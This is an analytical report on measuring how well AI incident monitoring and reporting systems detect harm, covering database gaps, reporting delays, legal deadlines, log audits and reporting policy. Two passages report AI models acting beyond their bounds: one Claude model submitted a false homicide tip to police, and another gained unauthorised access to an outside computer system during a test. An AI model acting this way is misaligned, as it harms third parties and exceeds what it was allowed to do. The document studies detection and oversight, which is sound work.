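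A missing detail can hide an entire event. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 databases run by medical regulators around the world and reports that most do not mark which devices use AI. A report can therefore describe the patient, the date and the injury accurately and still be left out of counts of AI harm. The researchers had to search for known devices and screen the results by hand because language software was not accurate enough.

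AI incident databases also have gaps. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, 865 (46%) had no known start date, so they used the date under which the database listed them. Jiao and colleagues could not tell what kind of harm the individual child had suffered in 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%). They had aimed to include only incidents with enough detail to classify, so the share among all reported incidents involving children is probably higher.

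Missing details distort an analysis most when they are concentrated in one kind of event. Richards and colleagues found that 9.4% of AIID's incidents had neither a known developer nor a known deployer, and that 80% of these involved deepfakes. An analyst who drops records without a named company will therefore remove many deepfakes and few chatbot failures. It is safer to keep such records and calculate how much the gaps could change the results. For example, if 46% of incidents have no date and 30% of the dated ones happened in 2025, the true share for 2025 is between 16% (if none of the undated incidents happened that year) and 62% (if all of them did).

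## Timeliness from event to response

A missing date also prevents an evaluator from measuring how quickly a system worked, because the measurement requires the dates of at least two steps. According to German and colleagues, evaluators usually look first at the time between the onset of an illness and its report to the agency that can act on it.

For outbreaks, Buehler and colleagues measure a longer period, from the first exposure to the start of public health action, and use ten milestones to divide it. The table shows these milestones for a food poisoning outbreak and, by analogy, for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice after an update.

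| Milestone | Food poisoning | Faulty chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People eat contaminated food | Users receive the bad advice |
| Symptoms | They fall ill | Some follow the advice and fall ill |
| Behaviour | They buy medicine or see a doctor | They complain to the developer |
| Data capture | A pharmacy or clinic records this | The developer's system stores the complaint |
| Data processing | The clinic codes the record and removes the name | Software sorts complaints by topic |
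| Transfer | The health department receives the data | The safety team receives the medical complaints |
| Analysis | Software compares the count with normal levels | Software does the same |
| Alert | Software flags an excess | Software flags an excess |
| Investigation | Staff contact patients and hospitals | Staff read the conversations |
| Intervention | The department closes the kitchen | The developer withdraws the update |

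Few evaluators can date all ten milestones, but even a few dates show where the delays occur. If a clinic sends its records once a week, each record waits 3.5 days on average, and daily transfer would cut this to half a day. Faster transfer would make little difference if staff then left alerts unread for a month.

Delays can also prevent detection. Suppose a city normally has 20 cases of vomiting a day and an outbreak doubles this to 40. If only half of the day's records have arrived when the software runs, it counts 20 and raises no alert.

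An evaluator can measure delays only for events that somebody eventually detected, so a system that misses every difficult case may look fast. Suppose system A detects only 50 of 100 events, all within five days. System B detects the same 50 just as quickly and another 40 within a month. B has the longer average delay, although it is never slower than A to detect an event. It is fairer to compare the share of all events detected within five days (50% for both) and within a month (50% for A and 90% for B).

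### How fast is fast enough

The earlier example of shigellosis showed how few infections are reported to a health department. German and colleagues also judge the system too slow to control the disease. They cite a study in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then, the patient could have infected other people, who could have infected others in turn.

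For lead poisoning, health departments need quick data on exposure, because lead can harm children long before anyone notices symptoms, and reports of illness would come too late to prevent much of the harm. Blood tests, for example, can show which children have high lead levels, so that departments can find and remove the source. For chronic diseases, German and colleagues suggest that measuring the delay from diagnosis may be more useful than measuring it from the first symptoms.

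AI harms differ in the same way. If a faulty update leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice to 50 users a day, an 11-day delay exposes 550 people, and each day cut from the delay spares 50. A biased credit-scoring model may cause harm over years, and a rejected applicant may never learn of the bias. A regulator would gain more from an up-to-date list of the lenders that use the model than from faster handling of individual complaints.

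The 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it begins, one day to notify the responsible health authority and seven days to complete the first steps of the response. The shigellosis figure of 11 days is longer than the eight days allowed for detection and notification together, but the comparison is only a rough one because that figure is for single cases and the target is for outbreaks.

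Separate limits show which step needs work. If a country takes 13 days to detect an outbreak, notifies the authority the same day and responds within two days, it meets the three limits' combined total of 15 days but misses the detection target by six. Hiring more responders would not help.

### Why recent counts are too low

If reports take time to arrive, the counts for recent months are incomplete. Analysts can estimate the final count by dividing the number of reports so far by the share they would normally expect by now:

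corrected count = reports so far / share expected by now

If a database holds 30 incidents from a certain week and 60% of reports normally arrive within the time that has passed since then, the corrected count is 50. Statisticians call this correction nowcasting.

Abraham and colleagues estimated the expected shares for AIID's incidents with autonomous vehicles. They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The share of reports that arrive within t days is then

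F(t) = Φ((ln t − 2.84)/2.59)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Time since the incident | Share of reports expected |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% |
| 10 days | 42% |
| 17 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 59% |
| 90 days | 74% |
| 1 year | 88% |

These figures are correct only if the researchers measured delays in days. The paper does not give the unit for the two parameters, but each delay is the difference between two dates, and the average is in days. If the unit were weeks, half of the reports would take longer than four months.

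When California's ten-day deadline for collision reports expires, AIID would have only 42% of the reports that it will eventually receive.

A delay of this kind can make a steady problem look as if it is fading. Suppose 100 incidents that will eventually enter the database happen every month, spread evenly over the month. At the end of March, the expected counts are:

| Month | Incidents that will eventually appear | In the database by the end of March |
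|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 71 |
| February | 100 | 64 |
| March | 100 | 44 |

An analyst who used these counts without correcting them would report a fall of 38% in two months. The March figure is below the 59% in the previous table because most March incidents are less than 30 days old. Dividing 44 by 0.44 brings the count back to 100.

### Problems with the delay data

The mean delay for the vehicle incidents was 170 days, ten times the fitted curve's median of 17 days. A few very late reports can raise the mean this much. For example, if nine reports arrive after 17 days and one after 1,547 days, the median is 17 and the mean is 170. A mean of 170 days therefore does not imply that a typical report takes that long, and an analyst who needs to correct recent counts must know the whole distribution of delays.

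The paper's figures for reporting delays are hard to reconcile. The researchers corrected only the latest six months of vehicle data because they put the 95th percentile of delays at six months. But under the fitted curve, only 82% of reports arrive within six months, and it takes more than three years to reach 95%. Either the correction stops much too early, or the curve overestimates the number of late reports.

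It is also unclear whether the delays refer to the first report of each incident or to all reports. AIID had 565 reports on the 75 vehicle incidents, and many articles about a crash appear long afterwards, for example when a court case ends. Including such articles would lengthen the average even if the crash was added to the database soon after it happened. However, the researchers discarded delays of more than five years, which shortens the average.

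For deepfakes reported since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. The researchers let their correction multiply the latest month's count by up to five. Given the one-day median, at least about half of a month's incidents should be in the database when the month ends, so a complete month should need a factor of about two at most, and a factor of five would greatly exaggerate the count.

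The short delays recorded for deepfakes may underestimate the true delays. A dataset that ends in September 2025 can include an August 2025 incident only if someone reported it within weeks. It omits August incidents that are reported later, so the recorded delays for recent incidents are necessarily short. An analyst can reduce this bias by estimating delays from older incidents, for which late reports have had time to arrive, or by using statistical methods that adjust for the cut-off.

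But older incidents are a poor guide to current delays if reporting has become faster. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to appear in the database. Suppose 44% of a month's reports used to arrive by the end of the month, and 80% do now. If 100 incidents occur in a month, the database will hold 80 by month's end, and an analyst who still divides by 0.44 will estimate about 180.

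The correction also magnifies random variation. If ten incidents have arrived and the expected share is 44%, the estimate is 23, but any total from about 14 to 37 would be compatible with those ten. If none have arrived, the formula gives zero whatever the expected share. This matters for AIID's vehicle series, in which 57% of months have no incident. If one incident from a month will eventually appear in the database, there is a 56% chance that it is still missing when the month ends.

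Above all, the correction estimates how many events will reach the database, which can be far below the number that occurred. Suppose that 400 collisions happen in a month and that AIID, with a sensitivity of 3%, will eventually hold 12 of them. At the end of the month it holds five. The corrected count is 5/0.44, or about 11, which is close to 12 and misses nearly all of the 400. To estimate the 400, an analyst also has to divide by the sensitivity:

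5/(0.44 × 0.03) ≈ 380

The 0.44 comes from the delay data, but the 0.03 has to come from another test, such as a comparison with a fuller record. Multiplying sensitivity by F(t) also gives the probability that an event is detected within time t. With the same figures, the chance that a collision enters AIID within 30 days is 0.03 × 0.59, or 1.8%.

### Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Three laws set time limits for companies. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European and Californian limits, and *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, gives New York's.

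| Law | Urgent cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 72 hours |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final New York law adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer subject to both laws may have to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within 15. An earlier version of the New York law tied its definition to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars of damage, and also covered some events that only increased the risk of such harm.

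The European limits run from the day the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident, and California's 15 days run from its discovery. The deadlines therefore do not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered.

Suppose company A discovers an incident after 200 days and reports it two days later. Company B discovers a similar incident after one day and reports it 16 days later. A has met even the two-day limit, while B has missed the 15-day limit. Yet the authority heard about B's incident on day 17 and about A's on day 202. Because the limits run from discovery, a company that never looks for incidents may never face a deadline.

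The moment a company becomes aware of an event can also be hard to establish. Suppose an automatic monitor flags a conversation on day 2, a reviewer opens it on day 40 and the company reports it on day 50. The report took 48 days if the count starts at the flag, but only ten if it starts at the review. If a regulator accepts the later date, companies have a reason to leave flags unread.

A reporting form can show the delay before discovery if it has fields for the dates of the event, the first automatic flag, the first human review and the report. For harms that build up gradually, the company could give the earliest date by which it knows the harm had begun. The regulator could then publish the median time to discovery next to the share of reports that met the deadline.

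### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident from 2026 shows how the intervals relate to one another. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, filled out a form for tips about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. The form indicated that the sender might know something about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

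The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, a date confirmed by CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam; it had never reached investigators. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of behaviour without naming the organisations affected.

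The date of Anthropic's own discovery is the least certain. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company found out more than two months after the tip, which would put the discovery between 19 September and 7 October.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 19 September to 7 October | 63–81 |
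| Anthropic notifies the police | 7 October | 81 |
| The police find the tip in their records | 7 to 9 October | 81–83 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

Detection took at least 63 of the 81 days before the police knew, or at least 78%. That was at least eight weeks longer than the seven days the 7-1-7 target allows. Notification took between 0 and 18 days, so it met the one-day target only if Anthropic found the tip on 6 or 7 October. The police responded quickly at first, checking their records within two days. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing the model's training.

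Probably none of the three laws would require a report of such an event, because nobody was hurt and it did not make a catastrophe more likely. If the reporting limits had applied, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit if it discovered the tip on or after 22 September, and New York's 72-hour limit if it did so on or after 4 October. The published dates are too vague to show whether it would have met either limit.

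The milestones also suggest that searching the existing records sooner could have saved weeks, while collecting more data would have made little difference. The police website stored the tip when Claude submitted it, and Anthropic presumably had a record of the model's actions from the same day. The delay was in examining these records and recognising what had happened.

The spam label probably prevented harm, but the police department did not detect an AI incident, because nobody there knew that a model had written the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, he could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead before Anthropic called.

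### Searching old records

Anthropic found another incident even later. In January 2026, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company at first missed one of four incidents. It searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. The search left out a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a scan of them revealed the fourth incident. Anthropic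 disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

When a company finds incidents by searching old records, the delay depends on how often it searches. If it searches every 90 days and incidents are spread evenly over time, an incident waits 45 days on average for the first search. A search that misses some incidents adds to the delay. If each search finds 80% of the incidents still undiscovered, independently of earlier searches, the average wait rises to

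45 + 90 × 0.2/0.8 = 67.5 days

The assumption of independence is optimistic. Anthropic's first search left out a set of records, and if every search leaves out the same set, repeating the search will never find the incidents in those records.

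## What it would take to measure detection of AI incidents

A company that searches its own records, as Anthropic did, learns which incidents the search found but not how many it missed. To estimate the number missed, the company has to measure detection probability, which is the chance that its system detects a specified kind of event under stated conditions and within a stated time. Before it starts counting, it has to decide which kind of event to measure, what counts as detecting it, and which conditions and time limit apply.

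### A measurement plan

The table lists the decisions in order, for a developer that wants to test the automatic monitor on its chatbot.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| One harm, with a case definition | The chatbot encourages self-harm, or explains a method, after a user has mentioned suicidal thoughts |
| A population and a period | All conversations with adult users in the United States in March |
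| A time limit | The monitor flags the conversation within 24 hours |
| A source of events independent of the monitor | A random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag |
| Blind review by several judges | Three clinicians read flagged and unflagged conversations in mixed order, and the majority decides |
| Separate results by type and severity | Encouragement and methods; users with and without a stated plan |
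| Repetition | A new audit after each change to the chatbot or the monitor |

The unit of analysis has to stay the same throughout. *Catching One in Five* measured the checker's sensitivity for patterns of failure but used it to correct a share of single conversation turns. The paper notes this mismatch, which makes the corrected share only a rough illustration.

A reference record can easily lose its independence from the monitor it is used to evaluate. Suppose the chatbot displays a helpline number whenever the monitor flags a conversation, and some users complain about the message. The complaint file will then contain many conversations because the monitor flagged them, and a developer that used the file as a reference record would overestimate the monitor's sensitivity.

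The judges shouldn't know which conversations the monitor flagged, because they might give a flagged conversation the benefit of the doubt. They also need a written rule for settling disagreements before they start, so that the developer can't later choose the rule that gives the best result.

### Auditing the logs

Suppose there were 1,000,000 conversations in March. The monitor flagged 1,000 of them, and the judges decide that 600 were real events. They also read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find three real events. Then

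missed events ≈ 3/10,000 × 999,000 ≈ 300

sensitivity ≈ 600/(600 + 300) = 67%

If the monitor flagged only 480 of the 600 within 24 hours, the detection probability within the time limit is 480/900, or 53%.

Both figures depend on three conversations. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the monitor may have missed from about 60 to 880 events. Its sensitivity could therefore be between 41% and 91%.

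The estimate's precision depends much more on how many missed events the judges find than on how many conversations they read. If they find k events, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate, which is 58% for three events, 18% for 30 and 10% for 100.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate separately for each level of severity. Suppose 200 of the 600 detected events were severe and none of the three missed events was. By the rule used earlier for seeded cases, finding zero severe events in 10,000 conversations is compatible with as many as about 300 in the 999,000. The developer could say only that the monitor's sensitivity for severe events was probably at least 40%.

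### Larger and risk-weighted samples

At five minutes per conversation, reading 10,000 takes about 830 hours. Reading 100,000 takes about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of one person's full-time work.

A risk-weighted sample makes better use of that time. Suppose a separate risk score puts 50,000 of the unflagged conversations in a high-risk group. The judges read 20,000 of these and find 96 real events, then read 80,000 of the other 949,000 and find five. Each event in the high-risk group stands for 50,000/20,000 = 2.5 events, and each of the others stands for 949,000/80,000 = 11.9:

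missed events ≈ 96 × 2.5 + 5 × 11.9 ≈ 300

| Unflagged conversations read | Real events found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 3 | 67% | 41–91% |
| 100,000 at random | 30 | 67% | 58–75% |
| 100,000, weighted towards high risk | 101 | 67% | 60–72% |

The judges cannot neglect the low-risk group, because if they read only 2,000 of its 949,000 conversations and found no events, the group could still contain about 1,400 missed events. The risk score should also come from something other than the monitor, because the monitor scored all of these conversations below the threshold.

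At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that risk weights raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, the weights narrowed the interval by about 46%. Squaring the risk score narrowed it a little more, but raising the score to the fourth power made it almost three times as wide as it was with the plain score. With such extreme weights, a rule-breaking item with a low score rarely enters the sample, and when it does, it counts for a very large number of items.

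Other tests of the idea have had mixed results. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's simulation of a classifier for rare cases, in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking equal numbers from ten groups instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. But in one comparison in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), grouping items by the model's predictions was no better than random sampling at any sample size from 100 to 600. A developer should run a small pilot of both methods before relying on the weights.

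Repeating the audit also takes large samples. If the developer changes the monitor and reads another 100,000 random conversations, a change in sensitivity of less than about 11 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Real events are so rare among unflagged conversations that even careful reviewers can report more false events than real ones. Suppose reviewers wrongly count one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a real event. In the random sample of 10,000, they would report ten false events along with the three real ones. The estimated number of missed events would then be about 1,300, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 67% to 32%.

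If three judges read every conversation and made such errors independently, a majority would be wrong about a harmless conversation only about three times in a million. In practice, they are likely to misjudge the same borderline cases. It takes less work to have one reader go through all 10,000 conversations and a panel of experts study the 13 that the reader picked out. The panel can remove false events but cannot recover real ones that the reader overlooked. If the reader notices only 80% of real events, the three found imply a true total of almost four, and the monitor's sensitivity is about 62%.

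The same problem arises when a language model does the reading. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which describes a search of police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, warns of this problem when cases are as rare as one in 1,000. The paper's classifier had a weighted specificity of 1.000, with an interval of 1.000 to 1.000, based on 174 reports that people had checked. That interval is too narrow, because even if all 174 reports had been harmless and the classifier had made no mistakes, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.7%.

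Correcting for errors also works badly when the reviewer can barely tell real events from harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points to the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share. A developer can reuse old error rates for a new chatbot only if the reviewer errs at the same rates on the new chatbot's replies. That is doubtful when the new replies are subtler, so each new audit should measure the reviewer's error rates again.

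### Harm that leaves no trace in the logs

This kind of audit can find only events that a reader can recognise in a stored conversation. It cannot find the harms in the next table, or any event in a conversation that the company has deleted or never stored.

| Harm | Possible source of events | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A user follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later | Surveys of users; questions in clinics | Patients may not connect the illness with the chatbot |
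| Someone makes abusive images with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately | Police files, court records, reports from websites where the images appear | Investigators may never learn which model it was |
| A caller with a cloned voice defrauds someone who has never used the software | Complaints to banks and consumer agencies; surveys of victims | Victims may not realise that the voice was artificial |
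| A companion chatbot harms a child | Surveys of children; helpline records | Most existing accounts come from adults |

A survey can also test the monitor directly. Suppose 20 users say they were injured after following a chatbot's advice and allow the developer to look up the conversations. If the monitor had flagged six of those conversations, its estimated sensitivity for this harm is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. The estimate will be biased if people who agree to a search differ from those who refuse.

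Clinics are a promising source but don't yet collect the necessary information. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, found no validated questions about whether a patient had consulted AI before seeking care or what it had recommended. One case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, suggests that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, how often and for what purpose. The chatbot was not considered the main cause of that patient's illness, so a record of AI use alone would not be enough to count a case as an AI incident. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, which reports on patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but there are few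 estimates for patients.

Police files, which software can search, could help detect incidents that involve open-weight models or harm people who never used the AI system. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied language models to 2,977 British police logs. The models found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents, and correcting for their errors reduced this to 22.9%, with an interval of 19.4% to 26.7%. The correction worked because such signs are common in police logs. Cloned voices are probably much rarer, so people would have to check every match.

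Court records contain more detail, but they cover only the few cases that someone could afford to pursue, often years later. Children's own accounts are especially hard to get. Jiao and colleagues note that in all 1,331 of their incidents, the child's experience reaches the reader through a journalist, regulator, platform or party to a lawsuit.

### Privacy and access for outsiders

The audit in the example requires strangers to read 10,000 private conversations to find three harmful ones. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers obtain users' consent or remove identifying details, but they also cite research in which attackers recovered identities after such details had been removed. They acknowledge a conflict between collecting as little personal data as possible and keeping enough to reconstruct an incident.

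A language model could do most of the reading, with people checking the conversations it selects and a small random sample of the rest. The developer could then publish only totals. Pinterest goes further and never uses the labels from its measurements to act against content or users. That rule would be hard to defend for conversations about suicide, because the model or a person checking its work might read that someone plans to die tonight. The developer has to decide beforehand what they should do in that case, and tell users.

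Outsiders face a more basic problem, because they don't have the logs. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep records of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases usually lack material such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history.

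Access after a known incident wouldn't reveal the incidents the company missed. To estimate how many there were, an outside auditor needs some control over the sample. The auditor could write the case definition and choose conversations at random, while company staff read them on company computers. The auditor would then reread a few hundred of them on those computers to check the staff's decisions. This would keep the conversations inside the company and prevent staff from picking an easy sample.

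### Hidden misuse and unforeseen harms

A random sample includes conversations from people who hide what they are doing, but the judges may not recognise these conversations as misuse. A fraudster might ask for ten polite business letters in ten conversations, none of which looks suspicious alone. For this kind of misuse, an evaluator could start from criminal convictions. If court records identify 40 accounts used for fraud, the developer can check how many its monitor had flagged before the police got in touch. That share would probably overstate the monitor's detection rate, because criminals who get caught tend to be careless. Seeded cases can imitate more careful methods, but only those the tester has thought of.

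Unforeseen harms are hard to detect with this plan because it begins with a case definition. The developer can give part of the random sample, say 1,000 conversations, to judges who have no list of categories and mark anything that might have hurt someone. Three similar cases could justify a new definition and a proper audit. Complaints also help, since users can report that something went wrong without knowing the developer's categories.

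Harm that builds up gradually may not be visible in any single conversation. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten real and constructed cases. They found that rules which judge each incident separately miss harms that accumulate, and that rules built around distinct events don't suit continuing conditions such as the psychological effects of chatbot use. They cite the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as frameworks with such weaknesses. Their alternative, borrowed from financial services, is to monitor a continuing condition against a tolerance, a level it should not exceed. For instance, a regulator might survey the same users every six months and act if the share who say they have withdrawn from friends passes a set level. That would measure the harm without anyone having to decide when an incident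 began.

### Liability

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that liability also deters companies from recording harm. To win damages, a plaintiff must show harm, and a company that catalogues incidents may create documents it has to hand over in court. The log audit's estimate that the monitor missed 300 harmful conversations in a month would be the kind of document that worries company lawyers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor, who founded the AIID, once expected companies and governments to build and share their own incident collections, and writes that this hasn't happened as hoped.

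McGregor argues from experience and gives no figures on what companies record, but some evidence from other fields supports the argument. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. It also cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear litigation. However, physicians may not act as they said they would, and a company's lawyers may weigh the risks differently from a doctor.

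McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. Many companies already keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without labelling them as harm. These could supply events for testing a monitor. But to calculate sensitivity, someone has to decide which complaints describe real harm, and that decision creates the record of harm the company wanted to avoid.

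Legal protection for those who report incidents is another option. US pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so protection alone does not guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing and harms occur in many industries.

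Protection also harms victims if it hides evidence they need. A law could shield the audit's estimate and the judges' notes while leaving the conversations available to a court. An injured user could still obtain the relevant conversation, and the company would not be worse off for having done the audit.

### Proposals for reporting systems

Several researchers have proposed official reporting systems, which would give evaluators more events to work with. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and organisations outside the mandate, and reports from the public. One authority would set minimum requirements for all agencies, and an independent body would investigate serious incidents. Common requirements would address a problem seen in cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim report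 that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 separate incident reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) favors starting with a narrower duty. Companies would have to report only clearly defined, severe events and could report lesser harm voluntarily. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for a medical device failure. The paper warns that broad or vague duties could flood the system with poor reports. A narrow duty should give a higher PVP, but it would reveal little about common, less serious harm.

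Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They conclude that a single system rarely works well both for learning from failures and for punishing those responsible, because fear of punishment deters voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, with channels for different groups of people. Vague reporting duties also make evasion easier. When some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key.

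McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because collecting reports of them is politically easier and agencies have done similar work for decades. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would define many incident terms and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security incidents is practical, but it would delay collecting data on most of the harms to users discussed here.

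Good reporting systems can reach high sensitivity. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%, so it helps to collect reports from several groups. But a bird strike is much easier to recognise than bad advice from an AI system. People also tend to report problems to companies rather than government agencies. In a European poll of consumers who had reported a faulty product, 81% had told the seller or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% an authority. A regulator that relied on its own hotline would therefore miss most of what users report to companies.

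Collecting reports would not be enough for any of these systems to measure its own sensitivity. It would help to add two questions to the form: who discovered the incident, and had the company's monitor already flagged it? The regulator could then calculate the share of incidents discovered by outsiders that the monitor had already flagged. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) shows why the second question is needed. Of the 480 AI incidents it examined, internal monitoring had detected 24, or 5%, and people outside the company had identified the rest. This does not mean that internal monitoring detects 5% of all incidents, because companies rarely publicise problems they find themselves.

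### Detection rates in law and company disclosures

The reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specify which incidents companies must report and how quickly, but do not require companies to state what share of incidents they detect.

Sidhu and colleagues propose voluntary guidelines that come closer. Developers would set and document how many false alarms and missed incidents they would tolerate. They would readjust their monitors regularly, for example every month or quarter, and after each model update. They would also record the number of missed incidents, which would require a log audit or another independent source.

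The same paper compares the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. It covers practices including reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and monitoring of users and outputs, but lists no detection rates. Developers may have published rates elsewhere, such as for classifiers tested on prepared prompts, but those come from seeded tests. OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations, described earlier, estimate how common such conversations are, not how many its detector finds.

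Pinterest measures harm every day, but it keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential and reports only relative figures. In its data, the measured share of views that go to rule-breaking content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which matters to anyone who relies on complaints.

The nearest legal parallel to measuring AI incident detection is probably the United Kingdom's rules on detecting terrorism content and child sexual abuse material. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a platform to use detection technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy. An annex to Ofcom's consultation defined possible measures, including the false positive rate and the share of real cases that a tool misses (1 − sensitivity). MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026)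 reports that Ofcom advised the government on the standards in May 2026, favouring accreditation through audits and rejecting mandatory independent testing. An audit may therefore have to rely on tests designed by the tool's maker, which is a weakness if the maker chose easy cases.

In its latest decisions, published in November in *Online Safety* (2026), Ofcom recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unknown child abuse images. The announcement sets no detection rate. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such detection to a wider range of harms.
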